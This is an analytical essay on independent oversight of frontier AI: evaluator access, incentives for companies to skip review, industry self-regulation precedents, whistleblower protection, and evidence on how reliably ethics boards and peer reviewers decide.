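People who test AI models have begun to agree on the access they need. Transluce, a non-profit research group, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testing organisations. Transluce's *Governance* page lists two of the forum's documents. One, AEF-1, from December 2025, is a standard and checklist of minimum operating conditions for access, independence and transparency in independent evaluations. The other, an open letter from September 2026, calls on all frontier AI companies to let independent evaluators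 work inside the company.

More than 200 people signed the letter. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares it with three other open letters on AI oversight from the same year and says it calls for the conditions for credible evaluation to be increasingly standardised, codified and enforced. Enforcement matters because a company can withdraw from a voluntary checklist when the results become inconvenient. Pielemeier, whose organisation helped to produce one of the other letters, also found that few people had signed more than one of them. Companies could exploit this by choosing whichever group asks for least.

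Unlike an outside tester, an embedded evaluator could find out whether a safety report left out bad results, and could use the company's records to compare a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. Many companies use new models internally before releasing them, so an evaluator who arrives just before launch may miss months of relevant behaviour.

Companies have granted parts of this access case by case, for example to government testers and Apollo Research. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, read the model's written reasoning, and answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, but readers could not tell what the report might otherwise have contained.

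Long stays inside a company also make capture more likely. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim studied how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised large banks. Some of its supervisors worked in the banks' offices. New York Fed employees told Beim that supervisors had become too deferential, and one had seen it happen within three weeks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long inspectors stationed at a power plant normally stay there. AI evaluators could rotate in the same way, and barring them from taking a job at the company for a year or two afterwards would remove another reason to be lenient.

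### Protecting secrets without hiding the findings

Companies have good reasons to restrict access. A spy who copied a model's parameters could run it without any safeguards. An evaluator who also works with a competitor might reveal a valuable training method, even by accident. A detailed report on how a model helps with biological weapons could itself be dangerous. Company lawyers may also fear that a frank internal assessment will end up as evidence in a lawsuit.

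Most evaluators don't need a copy of the model. They can send experiments to the company's computers and get back only the measurements, or work in a secure room on machines that can't connect to the internet. The company can check their backgrounds and record what they open. A government laboratory with cleared staff could do the work on the most sensitive material. These precautions take time and money, but much less than building the model did.

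A company that chooses which records to show an evaluator can mislead them without lying. The evaluator should be able to see an index of all the records and pick some at random. If the company refuses access to a record, it should give a written reason, and someone outside the company should be able to settle the dispute.

Deciding what the evaluator may publish is harder. A company needs time to remove dangerous details and trade secrets, but an unlimited right of approval would let it remove criticism too. The contract could give the company 30 days to propose cuts, and allow them only on grounds listed in advance. The evaluator could then publish the rest, mark each cut and state whether any of the removed material would change the conclusion. A regulator or the company's independent directors would receive the full version.

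Even Meta's Oversight Board still has to press for this kind of openness after five years of working with the company. When Meta announced that AI would play a larger role in moderating posts, the Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* called for more assessment of the new systems, transparency about the findings and independent oversight of the change. Meta had never guaranteed the Board access to its tests, so it could ignore that request without breaking any promise.

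## Why researchers and companies resist review, and what makes them comply

Meta could disregard its Oversight Board's requests because it faced almost no consequences for doing so. Most AI researchers and companies are in a similar position, and many have good reasons to avoid review. Faster or more confidential reviews would remove some of those reasons. Other reasons would remain however good the reviewers were, and an oversight body can overcome those only by making the consequences of avoiding review more serious.

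### What researchers and companies have to lose

Scientists get credit for being first. In 2011 two teams had similar bird flu results, so if reviewers had delayed only one paper, the other team could have taken most of the credit. A team that expects such a delay has a reason to post its paper online before anyone can object.

A researcher's claim to being first is fairly easy to protect. In 1610 Galileo sent other astronomers an anagram of a sentence about Saturn, so that he could later prove what he had seen without revealing it at the time. A modern researcher could publish a hash of a paper, a short digital fingerprint that anyone can later check against the paper but that can't be used to reconstruct it. The hash would settle who was first, but the author would still have to wait for citations and job offers.

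Delay is harder on the junior scientists who do much of the work than on professors with permanent posts. The new US policy on biology research allows 90 days for a review, about an eighth of a two-year contract.

Academic freedom is harder to protect, because a committee that can stop a paper might block conclusions its members dislike. One safeguard is to let reviewers restrict only dangerous details, such as the protein designs that the Microsoft-led team withheld, and never the conclusions. Authors would also need written reasons for any restriction and a way to appeal.

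Companies have more money at stake than researchers do. If a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day, a 30-day review would cost the company $150 million, and some customers may sign with a rival in the meantime. Companies also fear leaks. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body with early access to every leading company's models would become a prime target for spies.

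Companies also fear that a reviewer's written warning will become evidence in a lawsuit. Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if they report their own unintentional mistakes within ten days to a system run by NASA. An AI law could similarly keep a company's confidential reports to reviewers out of court, but people harmed by its models might then lose evidence they needed.

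Companies seldom admit that they want to avoid published criticism, so outsiders can easily mistake this for another motive. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using data from volunteers to study political advertising on the site. Facebook said it was protecting privacy under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied publicly that the agreement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

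Some resistance is principled. Anthropic thought the Commerce Department had misjudged the danger of Claude Fable 5, and cryptographers have reason to distrust a review by the NSA, which also breaks codes. Others think the danger is too small to justify the burden of review. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the idea that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nvidia profits from rapid AI development, but that doesn't make him wrong. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear was "becoming a panic".

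Asking critics which reviewer they would accept helps clarify their objection. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) opposes a regulator under White House control but wants independent standards and audits. A critic who agrees that AI is dangerous but rejects every possible reviewer probably objects to review itself.

### A two-company example

Even a company that considers review fair and useful may skip it if its rival might skip it too. Suppose two companies are each about to release a model and can either submit it for review or skip review. The numbers in the table show how much each company values each outcome, including its profits, its reputation and the risk of a disaster.

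| | Company B submits | Company B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A submits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Company A skips** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B submits, A gets 3 by submitting and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by submitting and 2 by skipping. Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by skipping, and the same is true for B. So both skip and get 2, although both would have got 3 by submitting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

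If the expected penalty for skipping review is above 1, a company does better by submitting, whatever the other company does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, so if the authorities catch one in four companies that skip, the fine must be above 4. A fine of 5 makes the expected penalty 1.25. If the other company submits, skipping is then worth 2.75 and submitting is worth 3. If the other company skips, skipping is worth 0.75 and submitting is worth 1.

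Existing fines may be too low to make companies comply. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. Suppose a company earns €10 billion a year, a new model would add 10% to its revenue, and a review would delay the model by 30 days. Skipping the review would bring in about €82 million. The maximum fine would be €300 million, but with a one in four chance of detection, the expected fine would be €75 million, less than the company would gain by skipping the review.

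Reviewers can reduce the gain from skipping review by working faster. If they took 10 days instead of 30, the company would gain about €27 million by skipping review, and a fine of €110 million would be enough to deter it. A regulator could also take the product off the market, which may cost the company far more than a fine.

Companies that expect to face the same choice repeatedly might submit to review without the threat of a fine. Suppose each company submits until the other skips a review, then skips every review after that. The first to skip gains 1 immediately, but gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Skipping leaves it no better off if, after each round, the chance of another is at least 50%. This works only if each company can tell when the other has skipped a review. It also fails if they believe that the next model will decide the race, because the winner would have little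 reason to fear retaliation.

If company B is abroad and can't be fined, it will skip review. Company A will still submit if its expected penalty for skipping is above 1, but it will get 1 while B gets 4. Without the rule, both would have got 2. The rule makes A's model safer but leaves A worse off, so A has a strong reason to lobby against it or move abroad. The public may gain little if B's model is the more dangerous one.

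Governments can hold some foreign rivals to the rule by applying it to any model sold in their market, as the EU does. The rule is harder to enforce for open-weight models, because people can download them from a server in another country and keep using them after a ban. Governments could still fine businesses that used an unreviewed model, but individuals and criminals would be much harder to police.

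### Why some companies ask for oversight

Both companies in the example prefer 3 to 2, so both could sensibly support a compulsory rule even though they would skip a voluntary review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar argument. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, he argued that a single company that broke ranks could endanger everyone, however careful the others were. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what Amodei wants a law to include:

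- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or a company's internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee.
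- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has already voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose. This fits the two-company example, because a company can accept a longer delay when its rivals have to accept one too.

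Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives another reason for a company to act responsibly before the law requires it. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He bases this on his own experience, and the effect is probably weakest where safety costs the most.

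Companies may also accept a federal rule, even a quite strict one, because it could be cheaper to follow than many different state rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that federal law should override state laws on the safety functions it covers, but leave states free to regulate other matters, such as child safety.

Sacks sees a less generous motive in Amodei's plan, which he called obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would get rules that startups couldn't afford. He argues that testing and paperwork are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small, custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.04% for one earning $50 billion.

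The choice of threshold could make this worse. In October, Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, which would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He accepted in a post that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026), but thought that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross any fixed threshold. A limit on the pace of progress could also protect whichever company is ahead when it begins, and Anthropic is one of the leaders.

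Amodei's side has a good answer to the objection that regulation would burden startups. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework Anthropic published in June would apply only to companies that cross the computing threshold and also either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A startup that spent $100 million on a single large model would be exempt unless it earned more than $500 million from AI. It is unclear whether the draft bill includes the same revenue and spending limits. Amodei would also let the government block Anthropic's own releases and training, which is a big risk for the company to take just to burden smaller competitors.

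Sacks's argument about fixed costs is a good reason to exempt small companies, or to pay for reviews from a levy based on revenue, but it does little to justify leaving the largest companies unreviewed. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify, and an exemption could leave some of these unreviewed.

Like Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for limits. On the same day, they called for a shared cap on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, with companies proving their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. But VandeHei and Allen found that no new law had followed in the 11 weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs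 at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the companies have been designing a review body of their own. The idea comes from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a US standards body in July 2026. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models the new body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American brokerage firms under federal supervision. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would provide most of the money.

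Under the plan described in Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), companies would submit models to an oversight body up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Review would be voluntary until the process had been shown to work, then required for any model sold in the United States. If the tests revealed a major risk, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development. Amodei wanted stronger oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his preferred federal agency, which could block releases from its first day, to the Federal Aviation Administration.

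Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. The White House was soon considering a similar proposal, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly called Trump about it, and Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, says he reportedly advised against the idea. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, notes that industry would have controlled the regulator under either model then under consideration.

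OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal. Most of what outsiders know beyond that comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarises their account:

- The three companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.
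- They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.
- They now plan to go ahead without government oversight.

Citing later reports, Stan adds that the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said publicly what it could do to a company that broke its rules. As of early December, there was no sign that it had opened.

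The reports name only three founding companies, which leaves out Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who will write them and whose interests they will protect. Cohere competes with the three founding companies, so it has its own interest in who writes the guardrails.

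Competitors who agree to delay their products may be breaking antitrust law. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, then a self-regulatory body, after it made its members cut their telephone connections to an outside broker without giving him a hearing. Federal supervision gives FINRA some protection against antitrust claims. An AI authority without that supervision would have to be careful about punishing anyone, and especially about rules that kept outsiders from selling their models.

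### Three records of self-regulation

FINRA is much less voluntary than the planned authority, because American brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join it by law. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA makes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses brokers and settles disputes, all funded by its members' fees. It can fine a firm, expel it or bar a broker from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't use such power on its own.

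Even with these powers, FINRA has missed serious misconduct. Bernard Madoff, who ran one of the largest frauds in history, owned a member firm and had held senior posts in FINRA's predecessor. FINRA said it had no authority over his investment advice business, where the fraud took place, but its own 2009 review found facts that its examiners should have pursued. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite detailed warnings.

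The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records to study American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Nobody knows how much worse misconduct would be without FINRA, since no American industry is similar enough for comparison.

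The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better reputation. American utilities founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its teams, which include experts from other plants, inspect and grade each nuclear plant about every two years. Chief executives hear the grades at a private meeting with their peers, and the industry's joint insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can also fine a plant or shut it down.

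The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how the institute needed that agency's help with Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the agency closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote a damning letter to the company's directors, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

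American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, which suggests they were running more reliably. The institute probably deserves some of the credit, but the federal agency also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and competition later gave plants a financial reason to avoid breakdowns. Inspections didn't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

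The nuclear institute also had an advantage that an AI body would lack. Most utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a safer plant. AI companies compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety method may reveal how a company's model works. But they share the utilities' fear that an accident at one company could bring public anger and strict rules for all of them.

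The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, the main American trade association for chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required its members to adopt codes on pollution, safety and communication with the public. Members assessed their own progress. The association did not publish results for individual companies or expel anyone for failing to follow the codes.

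Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government data on toxic emissions from more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996, and allowed for differences in size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than was normal for their industry were more likely to join. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can join for the reputation and then do little.

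The study doesn't prove that Responsible Care caused the slower progress. Members and non-members may have differed in ways the data did not capture, and companies reported their own emissions. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and estimated that it raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In separate work they found that the programme reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. Companies may have followed the codes mainly where it was in their own interest, since an explosion hurts the plant's owner while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The association later added checks by outside certifiers.

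| Body | Must companies join? | Sanctions | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Yes, by law | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Yes, the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals |
| Nuclear institute | Not by law, but the industry's insurer expects it | Poor grades, higher premiums, pressure from peers | Yes, the federal agency can shut a plant |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Only to belong to the trade association | None used | None for its codes, though environmental law applied |
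| Planned AI authority | No, as reported | Not announced | None planned |

FINRA and the nuclear institute both had sanctions and a regulator behind them, while Responsible Care had neither. Three cases can't prove that these features explain the different outcomes, but the pattern fits the two-company example. As reported, the AI authority would resemble Responsible Care on sanctions and regulatory backing, although its founders modeled it on FINRA.

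The authority could do useful work without legal powers. Companies have little reason to cheat on a shared format for incident reports, and common testing standards would make their safety claims easier to compare. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would use industry money for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. It also calls for settling whether reviewers have guaranteed access to models.

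The founders could use a contract to deter companies from skipping an expensive review. Each member could deposit a large sum, which it would lose if an independent panel found that it had released a model without review. Big customers and insurers could also insist on membership. A company could still refuse to join, so the authority would eventually need a law like the one that makes brokers join FINRA.

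### Protecting whistleblowers

A company can be penalized only if someone discovers the breach. In the two-company example, raising the chance of detection from 25% to 50% halves the necessary fine, from 4 to 2. Employees are often the only people who know that a company has skipped a test or left a bad result out of a report, so protecting those who report it could be one of the cheapest ways to improve compliance.

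AI companies have sometimes made it risky for staff to speak out. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report. Weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

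California's SB 53 deals with part of this problem. It forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to a manager with power to act. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe the danger exists but doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who reports through it monthly updates.

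The main gap is that these provisions protect only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a hidden test result by chance might not qualify, and neither would most contractors. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect a wider group of workers nationwide.

Legal protection may not be enough to persuade people to come forward. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds and found that 82% of the employees who had made accusations under their own names said they had been fired, pushed out or moved to another role. The study also suggests that money helps. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.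 Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may explain only part of the gap.

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. An AI regulator could do the same, but only if it could impose large enough fines. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000, which is small for an engineer who might lose a highly paid job and shares worth millions.

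AI staff also need a safe place to report what they know. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned publicly that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". In November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. VandeHei and Allen write that Amodei's essay confirmed some of that reporting. Journalists can alert the public to such concerns, but they can't test an unreleased model, and an employee shouldn't give them the details of an attack on encryption. An oversight body with secure premises and technical staff could receive and check the evidence, and protect the employee from retaliation and the company from a false accusation.

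## Measuring whether review works and what it costs

Making researchers and companies comply with review is worthwhile only if the reviewers usually decide correctly and don't hold up too much good work. The natural place to look for evidence is medicine, where US law has required ethics boards to review much research on people since 1974, but nobody knows how much harm these boards prevent or how often they make the wrong decision.

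### What studies of ethics boards have measured

In 2011 the bioethicists Lura Abbott and Christine Grady published a systematic review of research on American ethics boards. The 43 studies they found covered the boards' membership and procedures, the time they took, and how differently boards treated the same project, but none measured how well a board protected people.

Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, searched more widely and found 198 studies from several countries. About three-quarters dealt with administrative processes, and only seven studied the people who take part in research. None of the 198 was a controlled trial of ethics review, and only two used data collected over time. One of these followed up projects a British committee approved in the 1970s. Researchers had completed 43% of them and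 abandoned 20%, but these figures don't show whether anyone came to harm.

Charles Lidz and colleagues observed 104 reviews by 20 board panels at large American medical institutions, and *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises the results. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of reviews, but in half they did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, which is one of their main duties. Among reviews of studies that posed more than minimal risk, 21% did not address how to reduce it. Members may have settled some of these points before the meeting, so the figures could make the boards look more careless than they were.

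Government inspectors mostly check whether boards follow procedures. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) oversee about 2,300 boards. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year and OHRP averaged about seven. The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections, while OHRP found boards breaking the rules in 52% of its routine ones.

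The two agencies use different categories, and OHRP did only 29 routine inspections in those 12 years, but its inspections are also much more thorough. An FDA inspection covers up to three studies, while an OHRP team reads the files on 30 to 50 and watches the board meet. A low rate of detected errors may therefore only mean that the inspection was superficial.

The most common faults in the FDA's warning letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. A board could fix both and still approve dangerous studies. SACHRP (2023), the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research subjects, acknowledges that FDA inspectors are unlikely to criticise how a board weighed risks against benefits.

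Even the basic numbers are unreliable. One organisation with eight boards reported the combined total of their reviews as each board's own. The agencies use these reports to help choose which boards to inspect. When the FDA later examined which boards it had selected for inspection, it found that less than 5% were independent boards, although independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research the agency regulates.

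GAO asked the health department to look for ways to measure whether boards protect people. It suggested testing boards with made-up proposals, having other boards audit them, and surveying participants. SACHRP replied that the existing measures, such as staff training and accreditation, were only proxies, and that without a randomised trial it would be hard to measure how much harm the boards prevent. The department held meetings and consulted experts. By December 2025, GAO had marked its recommendation as implemented, although it noted that the department "did not implement new approaches".

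### When two committees judge the same work

Since nobody has measured accuracy directly, researchers have often measured agreement between reviewers instead. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, recruited a random sample of 50 American committees that review experiments on animals. Each committee submitted three proposals it had recently reviewed, and another committee then reviewed them. The two sets of decisions on the 150 proposals were statistically unrelated. In most cases where one committee had rejected a proposal, the other approved it.

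The second committees tended to be harsher, perhaps because they were judging strangers' work in a study. *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a commentary on the experiment, reports that this harshness didn't fully explain the disagreement. The outcome of a proposal seems to have depended heavily on which committee read it.

NeurIPS has tested its reviewers in a similar way. In 2014, two separate committees judged the same 166 papers and disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (26%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a larger repeat of the experiment in 2021. The organisers randomly chose 10% of submissions, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and divided these reviewers at random into two committees, which did not know about the experiment.

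The committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers analyzed, or 23%. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If they had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The committees therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The true disagreement rate may be somewhat higher than 23%. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the analysis counts them all as agreements. Without them, the rate is 203 out of 764, or 27%. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) estimates from public scores that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers at ICLR, with no clear trend between 2017 and 2025. Huang's method underestimated disagreement when tested against the NeurIPS experiment, so the ICLR estimate may also be low.

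The committees agreed least about rare categories. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, again with only three in common. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. But most flags depended on who was reading.

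Duplicate review also caught some mistakes. The organisers planned to accept a paper if either committee liked it, unless there was a "fatal flaw". They rejected four papers for such flaws even though one committee had recommended accepting them. On two other papers, the committees could not agree whether the flaw was fatal.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two committees that approve everything will always agree but never stop anything harmful. Committees can also make the same mistake because they follow the same rule. Two university boards would probably both have approved the Stanford photograph study, because a federal rule limits what they can consider.

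Disagreements between committees can be used to estimate a minimum error rate. If every paper has one right decision, at least one committee is wrong whenever two disagree. The 203 disagreements at NeurIPS would therefore mean at least 203 wrong decisions out of 1,764, or 11.5%. The true error rate could be much higher, because the committees may also have been wrong on papers where they agreed.

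But some papers may not have one right decision. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded many of the disagreements that a committee had marked as close calls, the disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%. Similarly, SACHRP says that reasonable ethics boards will sometimes reach different decisions about the same study, because they have to balance principles that can conflict, such as respecting people's choices and protecting them from harm.

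Even in hindsight, people can still disagree about whether a review was adequate. Between 2004 and 2009, an American trial called SUPPORT randomly assigned premature babies to higher or lower oxygen levels, both within the accepted range. The babies on lower oxygen had lower rates of an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died. OHRP concluded in 2013 that the ethics board at the lead university had approved consent forms that failed to mention these risks. Senior NIH officials publicly defended the trial. OHRP put its action on hold while it prepared guidance on which risks count as "reasonably foreseeable", and it had still not finished that guidance in January 2023.

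To measure its accuracy, a watchdog needs some cases where the right answer is clear in advance. It should count cases without a clear answer separately, because a disputed decision isn't necessarily a mistake.

### One study at 43 clinics

Lee Green and colleagues reported in 2006 that they had needed approval at 43 US veterans' clinics for the same observational study of health care. The study was designed to qualify for a quick review. One site exempted it, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky.

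Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The team spent about 4,680 hours on the applications, or 109 hours per site. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form. Only 12% asked for any change to the substance or procedures of the study. Two sites insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

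This was a single low-risk project, and the people who reported the delays had suffered them. Silberman and Kahn (2011) reviewed the wider evidence in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* and singled out research at several sites, each with its own board, as the case where review was likely to be burdensome. They also noted that nobody was systematically collecting national data on how review affects research.

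Since 2020, the US government has dealt with part of this problem by generally requiring a single board to review each study it supports at several institutions. This saves a lot of work, but any mistake the board makes affects every site. An AI developer that needed approval from 20 countries before a worldwide launch would instead have to wait for the slowest reviewer. In the veterans' study, the slowest site took almost three times as long as the median one.

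### Do delayed trials cost lives?

Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that ethics review can kill people by delaying useful research. Their basic estimate of the deaths multiplies the number of lives a treatment saves each year by the length of the delay.

The ISIS-2 heart attack trial shows how many deaths a delay can cause. In results reported in 1988, 13.2% of patients who received neither aspirin nor a clot-dissolving drug died of heart or circulatory causes within five weeks, compared with 8.0% of those who received both. If 100,000 patients a year received both treatments instead of neither, about 5,200 fewer would die each year, and a 30-day delay would lead to about 430 more deaths.

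That figure assumes that the treatment works, and most trials don't find anything nearly as good. If one trial in ten did, and the rest found nothing useful, a 30-day delay would lead to 43 deaths on average. The figure also assumes that a delay in approval delays treatment by the same amount. It might not if the researchers could recruit staff while they waited, if another trial was about to give the same answer, or if doctors took years to change their habits anyway. The calculation also leaves out any improvement that the board made to the trial.

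But the argument also applies to trials that expose harm in existing care. The oxygen levels in SUPPORT were already within medical guidelines, and paediatricians changed the guidelines after seeing the deaths. A delay would have left more babies on the lower levels.

Defenders of review reply that scandals and lost trust also lead to deaths. In the best-known American case, the US Public Health Service studied hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932. Penicillin was the standard treatment for syphilis by 1943, but the Service did not offer it to the men with the disease until a news agency exposed the study in 1972. The economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated in 2018 that the revelation led many Black men to avoid doctors and reduced their life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years.

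Alsan and Wanamaker's estimate relies partly on the assumption that men who lived closer to Tuskegee would react more strongly. If something else was worsening the health of older Black men in the same places at the same time, the estimate is too high. It also measures only the harm a scandal can do. To count avoiding that harm as a benefit of review, one has to know how many scandals the boards prevent, and studies of their effectiveness have not measured this.

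For AI the same comparison is even more uncertain. Delaying a paper on cancer detection might lead to deaths, while delaying one on slightly better image generation would do very little harm. A watchdog could considerably reduce the total harm from delays by quickly clearing work that poses no plausible danger and prioritizing work with urgent benefits.

### Screening 30,000 papers

Because dangerous papers are rare, even good reviewers would mostly flag safe ones. Suppose that 30 of 30,000 AI papers are dangerous, and reviewers catch 80% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the safe ones. Nobody has measured these rates for AI papers, but they are fairly generous to the reviewers. At these rates, reviewers would flag 24 dangerous papers and about 1,500 safe ones.

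The reviewers find 24 dangerous papers and miss six. They also flag 5% of the 29,970 safe papers, or about 1,499. Of the 1,523 flagged papers, 1.6% are dangerous. If the watchdog blocked every flagged paper, it would block about 62 safe papers for each dangerous one. That would be worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a dangerous paper were more than 62 times the harm of blocking a safe one.

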